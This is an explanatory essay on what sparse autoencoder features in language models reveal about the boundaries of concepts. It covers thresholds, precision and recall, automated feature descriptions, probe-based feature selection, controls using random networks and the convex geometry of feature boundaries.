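# What sparse features show about the boundaries of a concept in a neural network

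## What is a sparse feature, and what is the boundary of a concept?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. They hope to break that activity into parts, called features, that a person can recognise and name. In a language model, one feature might respond to text about bridges, another to Arabic script, and another to mistakes in computer code. Each feature is zero on most inputs. Because a feature separates the inputs that activate it from those that don't, it could be read as marking the boundary of a concept, such as the line between bridges and everything else. Researchers use features this way to say which concepts a model has and what each one covers. Whether this works depends on what a feature is and what we mean by a concept's boundary.

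### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long. This list is the token's activation at that layer. A list of $n$ numbers is also a point in a space of $n$ dimensions, so we can ask where in that space the bridge passages fall.

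The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. If $\phi$ is the direction for "bridge" and $h(x)$ is the activation on input $x$, the projection $\phi^\top h(x)$ roughly measures how strongly "bridge" is present, and adding more of $\phi$ pushes the model's output towards bridges. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are best represented this way, from a weak version, that only some are. It finds good support for the weak version and substantial counterexamples to the strong one, including representations that spread over several interacting subspaces. If a model does not store a concept as a direction, a tool that looks for directions may draw the concept's boundary inaccurately even when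 it works as intended.

Looking at single neurons, the individual numbers in the list, is not enough because many of them respond to a mix of unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and their favoured explanation is superposition, in which the model uses more concept directions than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed small artificial networks doing this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), but warned that it was unclear how much carried over to real ones.

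Only $n$ directions in $n$ dimensions can all be at right angles to one another, so a larger set must include some that overlap a little. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives an example with five directions in a plane, 72° apart, like the points of a pentagon. When concepts 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the reading along direction 1 is $1 + \cos 72° \approx 1.31$, and the extra 0.31 is interference from concept 2. The number of directions that can be almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the dimension. The scheme works as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

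When only concept 2 is present, the reading along direction 1 is still 0.31. A direction can therefore give a small positive reading when its concept is absent, so a person or a training procedure has to choose a threshold below which readings don't count.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, and neurons that respond to several unrelated inputs do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample in which a network has one on-off neuron and four kinds of input, A to D. The inputs are equally common, never occur together, and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the average cross-entropy, the standard measure of prediction error, is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires on both A and B, the error is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training would therefore favor the neuron that fires on both, even though the network has no superposition.

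### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose, though, that activations really are sums of a few directions out of a very large stock. Then one can try to recover the stock. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of March 2024 that is now several generations old, and their equations are a good standard case. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation with $D$ numbers, and let the SAE have $F$ features, with $F$ much larger than $D$. The encoder computes how strongly each feature $i$ fires:

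$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{enc}} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i^{\text{enc}}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{enc}}$ is a list of $D$ learned weights, $b_i^{\text{enc}}$ is a learned offset called a bias, and ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights set the direction along which the feature measures $\mathbf{x}$, and the bias sets how far along that direction $\mathbf{x}$ must lie before the feature fires.

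The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the features that fired:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{dec}}$$

The reconstruction starts from a constant, $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$, and each feature adds its own decoder direction $\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{dec}}$, scaled by how strongly it fired. So a feature has an encoder, which determines which inputs activate it, and a decoder, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Their directions are learned separately and can differ.

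Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{w}_i^{\text{dec}} \rVert_2\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of each active feature, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. Ideally, the penalty would depend on the number of active features. But as Barez and colleagues explain, that count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and the sum of strengths is used instead. Each strength is multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder direction, $\lVert \mathbf{w}_i^{\text{dec}} \rVert_2$,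 because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every decoder direction to compensate, without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features.

The loss contains no labels or concepts, so a feature's cutoff falls wherever it helps to reconstruct activations with few active features. That cutoff may or may not match the edge of something a person would recognise. Sometimes the loss is lowest when a general feature doesn't fire on inputs that a narrower feature can cover (feature absorption). The reconstruction is also imperfect. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features fired, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with no features for whatever is in the remainder.

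Later designs change the rule for when a feature fires. TopK, described in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), keeps only the $k$ largest feature values on each input and sets the rest to zero, so whether one feature fires depends on the values of the others. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), gives each feature its own learned threshold and keeps a value only if it exceeds that threshold. The rule affects the shape of the region where a feature can fire. For a plain ReLU feature, that region is always everything on one side of a flat boundary.

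*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "feature" can mean a neuron, a direction or several other things, and some authors use it for a property of the text itself. With SAEs, it is important to distinguish the unit from what it is supposed to represent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that an SAE feature is a learned approximation of the model, not one of the model's own components. An SAE feature for bridges is distinct from the direction the model itself uses for bridges, if there is one, which the feature may or may not recover. Both are distinct from the concept *bridge*. Philosophers have long separated the vehicle of a representation (the thing that does the representing) from its content (what it represents), and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends making the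 same distinction here.

### Probes

An older way to look for a concept in a model starts with the concept. Researchers collect passages, label each one "bridge" or "not bridge", and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the model's activations. A dense linear probe may put weight on every number in the activation, while a $k$-sparse probe may use only $k$ of them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) developed sparse probes to locate concepts in individual neurons, but one can also run them on SAE features. With $k = 1$, training the probe means picking the single best feature and choosing a threshold for it.

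A probe's boundary comes from its labeled examples, so it is only as good as the labels, and it depends a good deal on the choice of negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for politicians. If the training set contains only names, some of politicians and some not, the probe cannot separate "politician" from "anything political". If it contains politicians' names and random tokens, the probe cannot separate "politician" from "person", because few random tokens concern people.

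Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish probes from SAEs by what the researcher knows beforehand. A probe needs a concept chosen in advance, while an SAE can turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for. They accept that SAEs have done worse when the concept is already known. They summarise results from Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who used 113 classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, a Google model from 2024, and found that classifiers built on SAE features did not beat classifiers built on the raw activations. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the SAE keeping only part of the information in the activation, which leaves less for a classifier that uses only its features. I think this is right, but it leaves open how much of any particular concept has been lost.

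### The edge of an extension

On the simplest account, a concept's boundary is the edge of its extension, the set of inputs to which the concept applies. A feature gets that boundary right when it fires on every input in the set and on no others. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) go further in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* and define a concept as a set of examples. They argue that this matches practice, since people work out what a feature means by looking at the inputs that fire it. An odd consequence of this definition is that the inputs that fire a feature always form some concept, so calling a feature jumbled only means that human vocabulary has no single word for that set.

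Philosophers disagree about whether concepts are sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three main candidates for what they are: mental representations, abilities, and abstract objects of the kind Frege called senses. If concepts are abstract objects, two of them can share an extension and still differ. For example, having a heart is different from having kidneys, even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys. If a concept is an ability, such as PhilArchive's example of the ability to recognise instances, someone can have it and still occasionally fail, as when a person who knows what a bridge is misses one in fog.

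A feature can still be compared with an extension, but these points limit what a match or a mismatch proves. A perfect match would not show which of several concepts with the same instances the model holds, and a mismatch would not show that the model lacks the concept. In practice, any test set is also only a sample of the extension. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), logicians tend to use "concept" for sets of real and *possible* objects, so the extension of "bridge" includes passages that nobody has written yet.

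### Precision, recall and the threshold

Given a labelled sample, two numbers describe the fit. Precision is the share of inputs firing the feature on which the concept is present. Recall is the share of inputs with the concept on which the feature fires. Write $TP$ for correct firings, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for misses:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

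In an invented example, an analyst has 10,000 passages, 100 of which concern a bridge, and one feature that looks like a bridge feature. She can count the feature as firing whenever its value is above zero, or only when it exceeds half its maximum.

| Threshold | Fires on | Correct | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 290 | 90 | 200 | 10 | 31% | 90% |
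| Half of maximum | 62 | 60 | 2 | 40 | 97% | 60% |

Both rows show the same feature, in the same model and on the same passages. Only the analyst's threshold differs, and changing it moves the boundary and changes the obvious description of the feature. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that low precision with high recall points to a unit that mixes concepts or to a broader concept than the one under test, while high precision with low recall may point to a narrower one. Here the same feature fits either interpretation, depending on the threshold.

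F1, a common summary score that combines precision and recall as $2PR/(P+R)$, is 0.74 at the higher threshold and 0.46 at the lower one. But F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit her purpose. Someone screening for dangerous requests, for example, might accept 200 false alarms to avoid 30 extra misses. A threshold of zero isn't a neutral choice either, because the encoder's bias determines where zero falls.

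Precision also depends on the proportion of passages that are about bridges. At threshold zero, the feature fires wrongly on 200 of the 9,900 passages that are not about bridges, or about 2%. If half the passages were about bridges and the error rates stayed the same, precision would rise from 31% to about 98%, while recall would stay at 90%. A feature can therefore have high precision on a balanced test set even if most of its activations on ordinary text are false alarms.

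Real features show the same dependence on strength. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script in a one-layer model. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. Among tokens that barely activated it, 25% were Arabic, compared with 98% of those with activations above 5. Script is unusually easy to test because the characters determine whether a token is Arabic. For vaguer concepts, Templeton and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the text that activated a feature matched a proposed description, so the scores depend partly on how the grader interprets the concept.

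The terms "specificity" and "sensitivity" can mislead because each is used in two ways. Anthropic's papers use "specificity" for precision, but in statistics it means the share of inputs without the concept on which a test stays negative. At threshold zero, the bridge feature has 98% specificity in the statistical sense but 31% precision. Bricken and colleagues use "sensitivity" for recall, while Tian and colleagues use it for the share of new texts that activate a feature when those texts resemble the feature's own activating examples. To measure this, they collect 15 activating examples for each feature, have a language model write ten similar texts, and count how many activate the feature.

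That procedure is attractive because it needs no label or description, but it measures something narrower than recall. A feature that fires only on the Golden Gate Bridge could have perfect sensitivity and very low recall for bridges in general. Ten of the 15 examples are also the strongest available, so the test is weighted towards the centre of what the feature responds to. Even so, in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024, 82 of 1,347 features that looked clearly interpretable fired on half or fewer of the new texts.

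The analyst wants to use her table to draw conclusions about the model. When the feature fires, she may infer that the concept is present, though at threshold zero she would be wrong more often than right. When it fires weakly, as it does on the 228 passages between her two thresholds, she may infer that the concept extends that far, perhaps to viaducts and piers, but the weak values could equally be interference. When it does not fire, she may infer that the passage falls outside the concept, but ten of these passages are about bridges. If she had searched the whole SAE and found no bridge feature, she might have inferred that the model has no concept of a bridge. That inference goes furthest beyond the evidence, because it assumes that one SAE's features include every concept the model has.

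## How is a feature matched to a concept?

The analyst in the bridge example began with a feature that already looked like a bridge feature. In practice she would have to find it among thousands or millions of unnamed features. She can start with a feature and look for a concept that describes it, or start with a concept and look for the feature that fits it best. Either method can produce a convincing name for a feature whose boundaries are quite different from those of the named concept.

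### From a feature to a description

An SAE has too many features for people to describe by hand, so researchers use language models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) follow a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They sampled 200 features at random from each SAE, excluding any that almost never fired. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, up to 15 of the passages that activate the feature most strongly and had it write a short description, such as "math expressions". A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used only the description to predict which of 100 test passages activate the feature. Fifty of these passages activate it at various strengths, and the other 50 are random passages that don't. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing scores about 0.5.

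The passages used to test a description need to differ from those used to write it. Otherwise, a description that only summarised 15 examples would get a perfect score, even if it poorly described the other text that activates the feature.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) explains the main ways to score a description. In simulation, the judging model predicts how strongly the feature fires, and the score depends on how well those predictions correlate with the real values. This takes a lot of compute. In detection, the judge only picks out the passages that contain an activating token. In fuzzing, the researchers mark some tokens that activate the feature and some that don't, and the judge decides which are marked correctly. Unlike detection, fuzzing therefore tests where in a passage the feature fires.

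Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations per feature on a stricter scale, from 0, where the description has nothing to do with the text, to 3, where it cleanly identifies the activating text. Every passage in that test activates the feature, so the ratings test precision but not recall. Recall was harder to assess because it is hard to generate text about a concept without biasing the sample. As a basic check, they ran their Golden Gate Bridge feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it activated strongly on all of them.

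A description can also score well while being much too broad. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) cite an example from Bills and colleagues of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the description "the word *stop*" gets a high score. Under the recipe above, all 50 activating passages contain "stop" and hardly any of the 50 random ones do, so the judge gets nearly everything right. The test almost never includes passages where "stop" appears without "don't" or "can't" before it, which would expose the mistake.

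If "stop" is the concept, this feature has excellent precision and poor recall. Gao and colleagues describe the same mismatch as good recall and poor precision, because they grade the description as a predictor of the feature. They expect the mismatch to get worse in larger SAEs, whose features are more specific.

A partial remedy is to replace English descriptions with patterns of tokens. For each activating passage, a program finds the shortest ending that still activates the feature to at least half its original strength. It then replaces tokens with padding to see which ones matter, and produces a set of short phrases with wildcards. Checking a phrase against a large body of text takes little compute, so researchers can count false alarms as well as misses. This method works for "don't stop" but would work poorly for sarcasm.

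### Contrasting cases: the code error feature

Another remedy is to test the feature on inputs that narrowly fail to fit a description. Templeton and colleagues did this by hand for a feature in their smallest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet. They began with a short Python function that adds two numbers, with the variable "right" misspelt as "rihgt". One feature fired almost continuously on the misspelt name. Several descriptions could fit that result, so they tried inputs that fit some of those descriptions but not others.

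| Input | Does the feature fire? | Description that the result counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The same misspelling in C and in Scheme | Yes | Bugs in Python |
| "Turn rihgt" in directions written in English | No | Typos in general |
| Division by zero in Python | Yes | Typos in code |
| A Python function told to repeat a message −1 times | Yes | Typos in code |

They also found that the feature activates on array overflows, false assertions such as 1 == 2, attempts to add a string to an integer, and programs that exit with a nonzero error code. They concluded that it represents many kinds of errors in code.

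These comparisons are much more informative than a high score against random passages because each rules out a description of the feature that fit the original example. The feature doesn't activate on the English directions, which contain the same misspelling as the code, so the misspelling alone isn't enough to activate it. It does activate on division by zero, which contains no misspelling, so a misspelling isn't necessary.

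However, the evidence consists of a few hand-picked inputs, with one English sentence as the negative example. It doesn't show how often the feature fires on correct code or how many bugs it misses. It also doesn't rule out other descriptions. "Code that is about to produce an error message" fits every row of the table and arguably suits the nonzero exit codes better, since a program can return one deliberately.

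Two further inputs would help to separate these descriptions. A function that misspells "right" as "rihgt" both where it names the variable and where it uses it runs correctly. A function called "add" that wrongly subtracts also runs without an error message. A feature for errors in code should fire on the subtraction, but a feature for impending error messages should not. Steering the feature made the model invent an error message for correct code, which fits both descriptions.

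Templeton and colleagues say they have not shown that the feature covers all forms of code error, and they suspect that many features represent different kinds. So if the feature did not activate on some bug, we could not conclude that Claude 3 Sonnet failed to represent that bug as an error.

Another feature fires on the names of functions that perform addition. It fires on "bar" when "bar" adds its inputs, but not when "bar" multiplies them. It also fires when "bar" only calls another function that adds, but not when that other function multiplies. The text in each pair is almost identical and the code differs in what it does, so the feature is hard to explain by surface vocabulary.

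### From a concept to a feature

The opposite method starts with labelled passages, as training a probe does. The analyst runs them through the model and the SAE and looks for the feature that best separates the bridge passages from the rest. Which feature she chooses depends on how she measures separation.

Gao and colleagues tried this with 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying sentiment or the language of a text. For each task they fitted a one-feature probe to every feature in the SAE and kept the lowest error:

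$$\min_{i,w,b}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)-(1-y)\log\left(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\right)\right]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$. The function $\sigma$ turns $wz_i+b$ into a probability, and the expression in brackets is the cross-entropy of that prediction. Minimising over $w$ and $b$ fits the probe, and minimising over $i$ picks the feature.

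Gao and colleagues take $z_i$ before the step that sets small values to zero, so the probe can place its threshold among values at which the feature wouldn't fire. A low error shows that the feature's direction carries information about the concept, but the boundary set by the feature's own cutoff might differ from the probe's threshold. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that the method relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural, since a researcher has to choose the 61 tasks.

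Selecting by F1 keeps the feature's firing in view, but it can treat very different features as equals. In the earlier sample, at a threshold of zero, the bridge feature fired on 90 of the 100 bridge passages and on 200 others. Suppose another feature fires on 30 passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and on nothing else. Since F1 equals $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, the scores are:

$$\frac{180}{180+200+10} = \frac{60}{60+0+70} \approx 0.46$$

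It's an exact tie between a feature that sprawls well beyond bridges and one that covers a single bridge.

The analyst could instead train a dense linear probe for "bridge" and choose the feature whose direction is closest to the probe's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. If $\mathbf{p}$ is the probe's list of weights and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the feature's direction, it is

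$$\cos(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{w}_i)=\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{w}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert}$$

Theвector $\mathbf{w}_i$ can be either the feature's encoder direction or its decoder direction, and the two can give different best matches. The encoder direction is the better choice for studying when the feature fires. But cosine similarity ignores the bias, so two features with the same direction would tie even if they had very different cutoffs for firing. And if most of the passages about bridges used to train the probe also mention rivers, the probe's direction will partly be a river direction.

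With a $k$-sparse probe, a researcher picks the feature with the largest weight. She should put the features on a common scale first, because a feature whose values are around 2 needs ten times the weight of one whose values are around 20 to have the same effect. A feature's weight also measures only what it contributes alongside the other features, so if two features fire on nearly the same passages, the probe may put most of the weight on either one.

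Building the match into the training avoids the search. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reserved one feature for each concept on a list, such as a person's birth city or university, and added a penalty when the wrong reserved feature fired. They tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with made-up biographies. But this method lets the labels shape the boundary, and Yang and colleagues accept that the one-to-one match results from this training and needn't reflect how the model itself organises the concepts.

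### Why the best feature needs fresh data

The best match among many thousands of features may be due to chance, as in any search over many candidates. Suppose the analyst labels only 20 passages and every feature fires at random on half of all passages. A given feature would match all 20 labels with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained has $2^{25}$ features, about 34 million, so we would expect $2^{25}/2^{20} = 32$ features to match every label by chance.

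More labels make perfect matches by chance extremely rare, but picking the best match from many features still inflates its score. With 100 labeled passages, half of them about bridges, a feature that fired at random half the time would match 50 labels on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Among 73,728 such features, the number in an SAE from Korznikov and colleagues, the best would match about 71 labels, or 4.2 standard deviations above average. On 100 new passages, that same feature would average 50. These figures are only illustrative, because real features fire far less than half the time and are not independent of one another.

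To get an unbiased score, the analyst chooses the feature on one set of passages and scores it on another. If she also compares thresholds, values of $k$ or whole SAEs, she needs a third set for those choices. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They ranked features by the difference between their average values on positive and negative training examples, tuned the probes on validation data and tested them on separate examples, 1,945 per task on average. They acknowledge a slight leak from the test data, because they had looked at test results when deciding which SAEs and values of $k$ to use.

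Testing on new data from the same source won't reveal that a feature succeeds for the wrong reason. In one task, a single feature distinguished human writing from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The feature fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In this dataset, the machine-written texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones more often ended with a space, and a held-out sample would have the same difference.

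The descriptions can be wrong as well. The best feature for recognising Italian places had an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, described as firing on mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English test sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature fired most on English and not at all on French, so its description was much too broad. Neither the description nor the English labels showed that the feature depended on language.

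### How SAE features did on 113 tasks

These examples come from a 113-task comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, which Peng and colleagues summarised. The tasks included classifying whether a headline made the front page, whether a tweet is happy and whether an athlete plays basketball. Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. They compared SAE probes, which were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 selected features, with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression on the raw activations. They repeated the core tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

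One study measured how much sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes added to a practitioner's existing methods. For each task, it selected the classifier with the best validation score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the test scores. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower when SAE probes were available.

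Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from SAEs with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples or class proportions from 5% to 95%, even though SAE features already resemble concepts and so might be expected to help more when data are poor. An SAE probe also did not beat logistic regression when they flipped up to half of the training labels. On eight tasks whose test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance because they had been translated, the SAE probe often did worse.

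An earlier comparison by Anthropic, which pooled information across all the tokens in a text, had slightly favoured SAE probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled SAE features in the same way on 60 tasks, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they gave the ordinary probes an effective way to pool tokens too, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

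The SAE probes that did worse than dense probes combined 16 or 128 features, and their performance generally improved as they used more. If 128 features together don't match human labels as well as a dense probe does, there is little reason to expect the boundary of a single feature to do so for most concepts.

A feature may describe the model accurately and still lose to a dense probe, because both are scored on how well they predict human labels, and the labels may be wrong. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels did look ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on whether 1,000 of the sentences were grammatical, and the vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the feature agreed with the vote more often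 than logistic regression did. This result favours the feature, but language models can misjudge grammar, and logistic regression also found mislabelled sentences.

### Features as suggestions

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are still useful despite such results, because their strength is discovery. They point to the same pattern in Wu and colleagues (2025), where four simpler methods beat an SAE at detecting 500 concepts chosen in advance.

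Their leading example is a study by Movva and colleagues (2025) of what makes people engage with news headlines. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that predicted engagement and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more engagement". This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than methods without an SAE did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

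Features are useful for discovery partly because, once a concept has a name, the researcher can label the headlines for it directly and discard the feature's values. A feature that misses half of the headlines about protests then does little harm, since the direct labels will cover them. If the feature is used for detection, those misses become errors in the result.

This argument is persuasive, but it doesn't extend to questions about a concept's boundaries in the model. In the headline study, the feature is used only to suggest the category, and a person or language model applying the description decides which headlines count as protest headlines. That is fine for learning about headlines. But someone who wants to know what the model being studied counts as a protest can't replace the feature with direct labels, because those labels show where the annotator draws the line.

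Peng and colleagues also mention two objections to their view. The most important problems may involve concepts that are already known, as in steering a model's behaviour. The division may also be too simple, since some recent work reports that SAEs do well with known concepts when researchers select the features carefully.

### Arbitrary labels and random networks

A good match can also be misleading. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so a dense linear probe trained on 1,000 passages has more weights than examples and can fit almost any set of labels. Testing the probe on new passages reveals some of these false matches, but not all. If the task is to label words, and the same words appear in the training and test passages, the probe could do well on the test by memorising each word's label.

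A control task measures how well a probe can score by memorising words. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, so that "river" is always 1 and "table" is always 0, and keeps those labels fixed across training and test passages. Since the labels don't follow any concept, the probe has to memorise them. If a probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task, memorising could explain most of its success, but it explains much less if the control score is 55%. The analyst can run a similar check on single features by shuffling her bridge labels and repeating the whole search. The best feature's score on the shuffled labels shows how much of the original score the search alone would produce.

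Testing with arbitrary labels checks the probe or the search. To check whether a feature reflects anything the model has learned, one can apply the same method to a model with randomized weights. Heap and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of open language models, using versions with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and used fuzzing to score descriptions of 100 features per SAE.

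In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across layers. Scores fell to near chance when every occurrence of a word got new random numbers as its input, so the method can give low scores. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models. This agrees with an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues, in which description scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

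A network with random weights hasn't learned what a bridge is, but it still treats the word "bridge" consistently unless the inputs change each time. An SAE can learn a feature from that consistency, and the feature may deserve its description and high score because it does fire on the word. Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks differed in how widely each feature's activity spread over distinct tokens. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, while features from random networks tended to stay on one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim that average description scores can fail to show when SAEs find more in trained models.

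Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. On Gemma 2 2B, ordinary SAE features had an average description score of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for a version whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting points. This result is less damning than it sounds, because the constraint left the directions plenty of room to learn. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02.

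The encoder was also free to learn when each feature should fire. Korznikov and colleagues ran another control that is more informative about boundaries, in which they fixed the encoder's directions at random and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. Description scores held up much less well there, with about 30% of features scoring above 0.7. So the scores do drop when a feature's firing follows a random direction.

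Selecting features by labels distinguished the ordinary SAE less clearly from one with random encoder directions. Korznikov and colleagues picked the single best feature for concepts such as a person's profession, the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. In one setting, the ordinary SAE reached 70% accuracy and the random one reached 65%, where guessing gives 50%. They attribute such scores to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will line up with a concept by chance. Testing on new passages wouldn't necessarily rule out these features, because a random direction can have a real but modest correlation with a concept such as bridges in every sample.

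## What shapes of boundary can a feature draw?

An SAE feature can divide activations only in certain ways, so its mistakes don't necessarily show that the model's own concept has an untidy boundary. Suppose the analyst has found the best feature for "bridge" and checked it on fresh passages, and it still misses some bridges and fires on some tunnels. The model's concept of a bridge could be tidy and the feature would still make these mistakes if the activations for bridge passages were arranged in a way that no single feature could separate from the rest.

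### Flat boundaries

A ReLU feature fires on inputs where its score, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$, is positive. These inputs form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU's learned threshold moves the boundary but keeps it flat.

A half-space is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If a feature fires on activations $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$, its score at a point between them is

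$$\lambda(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)+(1-\lambda)(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{y}+b), \qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1$$

This is a weighted average of two positive numbers, so it is positive. A feature that fires on a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge and on another about a footbridge must therefore fire on any passage whose activation lies on the straight line between theirs, whatever that passage is about.

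The boundary is flat in activation space, but it can mark a complex distinction in the text, such as whether a function performs addition. This is possible because the model has already done a lot of processing by the feature's layer.

An analyst can also require several features to fire together, a combination Zhang and colleagues call a unit. A unit's region is the overlap of several half-spaces. It is also convex, because a line segment between any two points in the overlap stays inside every half-space.

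### Three clusters on a line

For example, suppose each activation is a single number, and the inputs form a low cluster from 0 to 2, a middle cluster from 4 to 6 and a high cluster from 8 to 10. A ReLU feature fires either on everything above some point or on everything below it.

A feature that fires below 3 picks out the low cluster, and one that fires above 7 picks out the high cluster. No single feature can pick out the middle cluster, but a feature that fires above 3 and another that fires below 7 both fire on exactly that cluster. If the clusters are equally large, each of these two features has a precision of only 50% for the middle cluster, so either one inspected alone would look like a mix of two concepts.

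If we treat the low and high clusters as one concept, no unit can isolate it, because any unit that fires at both 1 and 9 must also fire at 5. This holds for any number of features.

Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of these results using convex hulls. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex region that contains it, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. Let $C$ be the concept's members and $D$ the non-members. One feature can separate them if and only if

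$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)}=\varnothing$$

so the two hulls must not meet. (The bar adds any points on the edge of the region.) If the hulls did meet, the score at a shared point would have to be positive because of the members and not positive because of the non-members. If they don't meet, a boundary halfway between their closest points does the job. For a unit of several features the condition is weaker:

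$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{D}=\varnothing$$

Only the members' hull has to be clear of non-members, because different features can cut off different groups of them.

| Concept | Hull of members | Hull of non-members | One feature | Several features together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cluster | 0 to 2 | 4 to 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Middle cluster | 4 to 6 | 0 to 10 | No | Yes |
| Low and high clusters | 0 to 10 | 4 to 6 | No | No |

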